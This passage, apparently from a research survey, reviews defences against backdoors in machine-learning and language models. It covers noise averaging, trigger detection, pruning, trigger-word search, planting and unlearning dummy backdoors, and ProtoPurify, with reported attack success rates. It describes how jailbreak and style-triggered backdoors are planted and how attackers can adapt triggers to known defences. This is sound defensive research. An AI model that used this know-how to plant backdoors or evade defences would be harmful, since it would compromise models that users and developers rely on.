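Defenders may be able to remove a backdoor they cannot detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues propose averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of each input. If the noise is much larger than the change the trigger makes to the input, the trigger has little effect on the averaged answer. But an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that makes a larger change. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adds that an attacker can corrupt the answers for a chosen input and all inputs near it without noticeably reducing the model's average accuracy.

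Their own method avoids querying the suspicious input or its neighbours. They illustrate this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some inputs. Suppose it works modulo 100 and the user wants 17 + 25. The user picks a random number, such as 40, and has the program compute 17 + 40 and 25 − 40, which are 57 and 85 modulo 100. The program then adds these results to get 142, which is 42 modulo 100. The program never computes 17 + 25 directly, so a false answer planted there does no harm. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error unlikely.

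Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods work when the correct labels nearly follow a linear function or a polynomial. For some simple yes-or-no functions, such as those that depend on only a few input values, the methods can produce an entire clean model. The defender only needs to query the suspect model. The proofs hold however the attacker built the model, even if the backdoor is undetectable.

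However, the theorems make assumptions about the task, and the paper shows that no such guarantee can hold for every data distribution. Nobody knows a simple formula that turns the pixels of a street photograph into the right traffic-sign label. The theorems also don't cover clipping, pruning or fine-tuning, which change what happens inside the network and have no comparable guarantee. They do show that a backdoor can be removable even if it is undetectable.

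### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Detection may also be easier once a suspicious input has arrived. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from an agreed class of functions.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
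3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class, which gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender can read the whole function. The attacker cannot choose the trigger, because defence would otherwise be impossible. This differs from the usual attack, in which one pattern works on many images.

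If computing time is unlimited, the answer depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender can win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by this dimension. To do so, the defender relearns the function from a few inputs labelled by the suspect model, which are unlikely to include any of the altered inputs. The defender then uses the relearned function to predict the new input's label and compares the prediction with the model's answer, repeating the whole process and taking a majority vote.

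With limited computing time, a defender can efficiently protect any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently, but the reverse does not hold. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes ordinary computer programs of reasonable size. The proof assumes that obfuscation is possible, meaning that programs can be rewritten so that two with identical behaviour are indistinguishable.

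The theorem about flagging inputs also limits repair. If an efficient repair always restored the original function, a defender could run the model before and after repair on the same input and flag the input if the outputs differ. So no efficient combination of clipping, pruning and fine-tuning can restore the right answer on triggered inputs for every possible circuit. The theorem does not rule out these repairs for networks trained to recognise photographs, which may be much easier to defend than deliberately obfuscated circuits.

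### What poisoning cannot hide

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that an attacker who only poisons data cannot plant a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for a defender to learn, provided the defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The trigger rule decides whether an input contains the trigger. If it enters the model only through the labels of the training data, the model has to learn it from those labels, so the defender can learn it too by repeating the training.

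Kaneko tested this on four language models, using secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attackers' models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defenders' models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, neither side did better than chance. The attackers' models had largely memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

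The proof covers poisoning with false labels, but not clean-label attacks or attacks such as Adap-Blend that use weaker triggers in training than at test time. It also does not cover edited weights or tampered randomness, the kinds of methods that the cryptographic backdoors above rely on.

The theorem concerns reconstructing the rule, so it does not show whether clipping, pruning or fine-tuning would work. It also requires labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a post-training defender normally lacks. Kaneko suggests these examples could come from attempts to provoke the backdoor or from analysing an attack after it has happened.

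## Do these defences work outside image classification?

Searching for large margins requires an input that can change in tiny steps and a model that chooses from a short list of classes. An image classifier meets both requirements, as does a network that recognises a fixed set of spoken commands. A language model meets neither, because it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and can't change in tiny steps, and its output can be any text. It produces that text one token at a time, computing a logit for every token in its vocabulary to choose the next one.

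The attacker's goal changes too. A jailbreak backdoor, for example, makes a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse, and many different answers would count as a success. The trigger may be a rare word or phrase, a writing style, a sentence structure or a topic. In virtual prompt injection, any mention of a chosen topic makes the model behave as if the prompt contained an extra instruction from the attacker. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls such attacks triggerless, because the input need not contain any fixed wording that a defender could recover.

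### Margins and ceilings in a language model

MM-BD starts from random pixels and adjusts them in small steps along a gradient, but words can't be changed in small steps. A defender could instead search over embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network uses to represent tokens. The result might not correspond to any text, so a large margin there would not show that an attacker could achieve it with real text. Trying every text is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ strings of only three tokens.

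Comparing margins between classes is also difficult. If each token counts as a class, a backdoor that always makes the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" favours one first token, but one that switches the output to French favours no single token, because the right French word depends on the sentence. Ordinary text produces large margins too. After "the United States of", a good model gives almost all the probability to one next word.

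Clipping carries over more easily, because a cap on an activation works the same way for text, and UNIT had some success on a vision transformer. MM-BM's objective could compare next-token logits on clean text before and after clipping, though MMAC would still need a margin search. Finding the normal range of each activation is harder. Bounds fitted only to English prose might damage the model's ability to write French or code, but bounds fitted to French as well might not stop a backdoor that makes the model switch to French. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of such a backdoor, in which the trigger mostly activated the same attention heads that normally encode the output language. If ordinary French text activates these heads as strongly as the trigger does, a cap high enough for French would not reduce the trigger's effect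 on them.

BadActs, a defence for text models, also corrects abnormal activations. Chen and colleagues list it among the defences that need clean data from the model's own task. This requirement is much more demanding for a general-purpose model than for a classifier.

### Speech, point clouds and text classifiers

MM-BD made no mistakes on spoken commands and a few on point clouds. The networks in both tests sort numerical inputs into fixed classes, so these results are little evidence of how well MM-BD would work on text.

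Pruning has had less success in text classifiers. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tested six pruning methods on BERT, an older language model that they used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The simplest method measures how strongly the loss on clean reviews depends on each attention head, and deletes the least important heads, stopping before accuracy falls below 85%. It then fine-tunes the pruned model on clean reviews. The defender has about 60,000 of these, far more clean examples than defenders have in most image experiments.

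The table shows the share of negative reviews with a trigger that the model classified as positive. The ± figures give the spread.

| Repair | Sentence-structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 41.7 ± 4.0% | 35.4 ± 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 33.4 ± 3.9% | 28.2 ± 3.8% |
| Best pruning method | 31.7 ± 0.9% | 28.1 ± 1.5% |

Pruning barely improved on faster fine-tuning, and the best pruning method was different for each trigger. Some of the remaining errors may not come from the backdoor, because rewriting a review can also cause a clean model to misclassify it. The size of that effect is unknown because there was no clean model for comparison.

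### Searching for trigger words

Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the US TrojAI programme, so it matters whether a search can cope with discrete text. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, look for trigger words in pre-trained language models that other people will fine-tune for their own tasks. Their search estimates from the gradient how much the search loss L would change if it replaced the current word t with another word w:

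change in L ≈ (e_w − e_t)·∇L

Here e_t is the embedding of the current word, e_w is the embedding of its possible replacement, and ∇L is the gradient at the current word. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with e_t = (1, 0) and a gradient of (2, −1). Switching to a word at (0, 1) would change the loss by about −3, and switching to a word at (2, 0) would change it by about +2, so the search would choose the first. The estimate is accurate only for small steps, but the embeddings of real words can be far apart, so the search can get stuck.

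Patronus searches for several triggers at once, looking for words that move the internal features of different sentences far from their usual place and to nearly the same point. In a clean BERT, adding a trigger word left a sentence's features almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the original. In a backdoored BERT, the similarity was 0.08, while different sentences containing the trigger had a similarity of 0.99 to each other. CEPA uses much the same sign in image classifiers, a large feature shift shared by all triggered inputs.

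Zhao and colleagues report that Patronus found at least 98.3% of backdoors across 15 models and nine tasks. Detection is easier in their setting because the attacker does not know the later task and so trains the model to map each trigger to a preset list of features, which makes the triggered inputs cluster tightly. The search draws on a list of 7,000 words, so it suits triggers made of words better than triggers based on style or topic.

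### Planting a backdoor in order to remove another

A different approach avoids the search by using a trigger that the defender already knows. The defender plants a backdoor in the suspect model and then trains the model to ignore it, in the hope that any other backdoor weakens too. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, test this mainly on jailbreak backdoors, using attacks from BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for language models. For a finished model, the procedure has two steps:

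1. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and on 200 harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals.
2. Fine-tune it again on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", this time paired with refusals.

Both steps use LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Together, the two steps took less than nine minutes on one graphics card for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

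The next table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama 3.1 8B for three unknown triggers. Any answer without a typical refusal phrase counts as a success. CROW fine-tunes the model to keep its activations consistent from one layer to the next. BEEAR looks for an internal shift that makes the model comply with harmful requests, then trains the model to refuse them despite the shift.

| Repair | Random string | Shakespeare style | Sentence structure |
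|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
| Pruning | 74.7% | 91.9% | 70.7% |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 82.8% | 87.9% | 68.7% |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% |
| Planting and unlearning | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

Planting and unlearning was clearly the best repair in this test. BEEAR also did well against the random string, but it cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. Pruning removed only about 0.15% of all parameters, so this is not a fair test of pruning in general. Planting and unlearning slightly raised the helpfulness score on Llama but lowered it on Mistral 7B, from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

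The method also worked against a backdoor that made Llama give wrong answers to mathematics questions. Unlearning raised accuracy on triggered questions from 2% to 70.5%, close to the 72% on ordinary questions. Like recovered accuracy in image classifiers, this accuracy measures whether the right answer returns.

However, the defender has to know what the attacker wants. In one test, the planted backdoor made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid", while the unknown one was a jailbreak. Unlearning reduced the planted backdoor's success rate to 2% or less in all three models. The jailbreak's fell only from 79.8% to 61.6% on Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% on Qwen, and it did not fall on Mistral. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several backdoors with different goals, but they have not tested this, and there is no limit to the possible goals.

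### Do different backdoors share a mechanism?

The proposed explanation is that backdoors with the same goal use some of the same internal machinery. To test it, Iwahana and colleagues recorded a layer's activations h for the same requests with and without a trigger t, and averaged the difference:

change(t) = average over requests x of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

From the middle layers onward, the directions of these changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two odd strings. The similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8 for an odd string paired with a writing style or a sentence structure.

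Similar answers could produce similar activations even without a shared mechanism, so two further checks tested this explanation. In the first, the similarity stayed high on requests where the two triggers produced very different answers, but only 4 of 99 requests qualified. The second added a jailbreak that needs no backdoor, using a string of characters computed to make the model comply. On 16 requests where all three methods produced similar answers, the two backdoors' activations resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak's. Both checks suggest a shared mechanism, but they used very few examples and a model that had learned both backdoors in the same training run. A backdoor that a defender adds later might have less of its mechanism in common with the one already there.

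Part of the effect may not depend on planting a trigger. Before any planting, the Llama model with the random-string backdoor gave harmful answers to 33.3% of requests containing the dummy trigger "BadMagic", compared with 5.1% of requests without a trigger. That model had apparently learned to respond to odd strings in general. When the dummy trigger was a Bible-like style, it worked 82% to 86% of the time on all three backdoored Llama models before planting, perhaps because the rewriting disguised the harmful requests. In these cases planting added little, and most of the effect may have come from training the model to refuse such requests. A control experiment could test this by skipping the planting step and training only on refusals to requests with the dummy trigger.

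Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors with different goals in Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made its tone positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lower case, or produced one of two fixed sentences. Each trigger consisted of three unusual words. To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary texts, without otherwise changing them, and trained the model on the set. This took 20 training steps of about 4 million tokens each, far more text than Iwahana and colleagues used.

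On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German, capitals or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor hardly affected the French one. The two fixed-sentence backdoors almost always remained after other kinds were removed. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not weaken the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the suppression.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each component of the network shifted during each removal. Write d_i(ℓ) for the average shift of component ℓ during removal i. The distance between removals i and j is

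Σ |d_i(ℓ) − d_j(ℓ)|

with the sum over all components. They measured these shifts on texts containing the target backdoor's trigger. The closer another removal came to the target's own removal, the lower the target's ASR tended to be. The rank correlation was about 0.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together.

This measure compares only the sizes of the shifts. If a component moves by 0.2 in one direction during one removal and by 0.2 in the opposite direction during another, it adds nothing to the distance. Many points in the correlation come from successive steps of the same training run, so they are not independent evidence. A defender cannot use the measure to predict success, because computing it requires the attacker's trigger.

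Bouger and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that the triggers had a similar form. The model may have learned to ignore three unusual words in a row. When the researchers replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the emoji backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one.

Most of these experiments also planted all eight backdoors together, whereas a real defender would add one to a model that already had the attacker's. The closest test of that situation used Gaperon, a family of French-English models whose makers had deliberately included language-switching backdoors during original training. Bouger and colleagues later added a lower-case backdoor to the 8-billion-parameter version and found that removing it weakened the older ones.

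The two studies seem to disagree about whether unlearning a backdoor with one goal also weakens backdoors with another, but their results are easier to reconcile if the kind of goal matters. "You are stupid" and the "BOB" sentence are both fixed phrases, and unlearning either had little effect on at least one backdoor with a more general behaviour. Switching languages and changing capitals both alter how the model continues a text, so training it to continue normally may correct both.

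### Overwriting the attacker's answer

An earlier version of the idea, *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025), does not require the defender to know the attacker's goal. The defender plants two backdoors that both produce a harmless fixed reply, "What can I say". An extra penalty pulls the final-layer activations of the two triggers together. According to the paper, the attacker's trigger then also starts to produce the harmless reply. A second round of training replaces that reply with correct answers.

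They disabled attention heads one at a time in the most important layers to test how much the model relied on each. In a Qwen model, this reduced the success of the attacker's trigger by 40% on average before they planted their own backdoors and by 94% afterwards. The layer that mattered most also moved from the 18th to the 4th, the layer the planted backdoors used. This is more direct evidence than similar activations, because disabling a head shows that the backdoor depends on it.

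The method reduced the average ASR to 4.4%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning left it at 41% to 90%, depending on the model. The paper reports the 4.4% as a result across several benchmarks, but the figure equals the average for three models on a single dataset of film reviews. In separate tests on models whose backdoors were inserted by editing weights or by training on human preferences, the ASR was at most 8.3%. Lin and colleagues therefore provide some evidence, which most image defences lack, that the method works against backdoors inserted in different ways.

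*BackFlush* (2026) follows the same two steps but also tries to preserve a watermark, a hidden signature that identifies the model's owner. Raising the model's loss on the planted data removed the backdoors but also destroyed the watermark, so the method unlearns the planted data with a gentler, rotation-based update.

### When the original backdoor survives

In September 2026, *Backdoor in the Loop* reported a clear failure of planting and unlearning on a suspect retriever, a model that converts questions and documents into lists of numbers and returns the documents closest to a question. A language model then uses these documents to write an answer. The retriever's scores before planting and unlearning match those of a model that had learned to return a page about Pavia Cathedral whenever the question contained the word "author".

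The defence adapted BPO, a method for image classifiers in which the defender plants a backdoor and then unlearns it. In one version, every question with the defender's trigger led to the same document. On 512 training pairs, this planted backdoor worked 100% of the time after planting and 0% after unlearning, but the attacker's backdoor survived. On questions that require combining several documents, the answer score with the attacker's trigger was 28.1 out of 100 before the defence and 26.0 afterwards, compared with 56.0 on clean questions. Another version, which led triggered questions to many different wrong documents, also failed.

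The retriever may lack a mechanism that both backdoors have to use. Every jailbreak backdoor must overcome the model's tendency to refuse, so training the model to refuse again can weaken many of them at once. A retriever's backdoor only needs to move questions that contain its trigger close to a particular document. Moving one trigger's questions back doesn't necessarily affect another trigger that moves its questions somewhere else.

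The training methods also differed. Lin and colleagues use a penalty that pulls the planted triggers together to strengthen the overwriting, and the retriever experiment did not. The reported results do not show whether the attacker's trigger started to return the defender's document after the planting step. If it did not, the planted backdoor never overwrote the original one, and unlearning the planted backdoor could not be expected to remove both. The results also do not compare how the two triggers change the retriever's activations. *Backdoor in the Loop* leaves a better adaptation to retrievers for future work.

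A defender cannot test the repair by checking whether the planted trigger still works. In the retriever, and in Iwahana and colleagues' test with different goals, the planted trigger stopped working while the attacker's trigger continued to work.

### A template from simulated attacks

ProtoPurify, the method in *Plato's Form*, plants backdoors in separate copies of a clean base model and leaves the suspect model alone until the repair. For each simulated attack, it fine-tunes one copy on poisoned data and another on the clean version of the same data. Subtracting the clean copy's weights from the backdoored copy's gives roughly the change the backdoor caused. ProtoPurify averages these changes over several attacks to get a prototype, a template of what a backdoor does to the weights.

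The defender then subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and chooses the prototype that best matches the result. In the later layers, the method splits each weight matrix's change, ΔW, into independent components:

ΔW = Σ λ_i·a_i·b_iᵀ

Here λ_i is the strength of component i, and a_i and b_i determine its direction. If a component overlaps unusually strongly with the prototype, the method multiplies its strength by 1 − α. With α = 0.9, a strength of 5 becomes 0.5. Once the prototypes exist, repairing a model takes 5 to 10 minutes, and the defender can reuse the prototypes for other models built on the same base.

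Chen and colleagues' claim that ProtoPurify reduces the ASR to below 10% holds for their tests on generated text, where the ASR fell to between 6.0% and 9.0%. In their classification tests, however, the ASR stayed above 10% in 24 of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack, and was highest, at 33.1%, for a topic-based attack on Mistral.

The generation results also test generality better than the classification results do. The simulated attacks appear to be the same four used in the classification tests, although the datasets differ. Two of the three attacks on generated text were not among the simulated ones, and ProtoPurify still reduced their ASR to at most 8.5%. On two models without a backdoor, ProtoPurify lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 89.4% and from 92.8% to 90.2%.

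An attacker who knows how ProtoPurify works can strengthen the components that it is likely to weaken. Strengthening them by a factor of 1.5 cut the model's clean accuracy to 48.3% on one dataset, so Chen and colleagues tested a factor of 1.2 instead. When the attacker did not have the defender's exact prototype, ProtoPurify still reduced the average attack success rate to 8.6% on one dataset and 11.1% on another. The method needs the weights of the clean base model, which a defender may not have.
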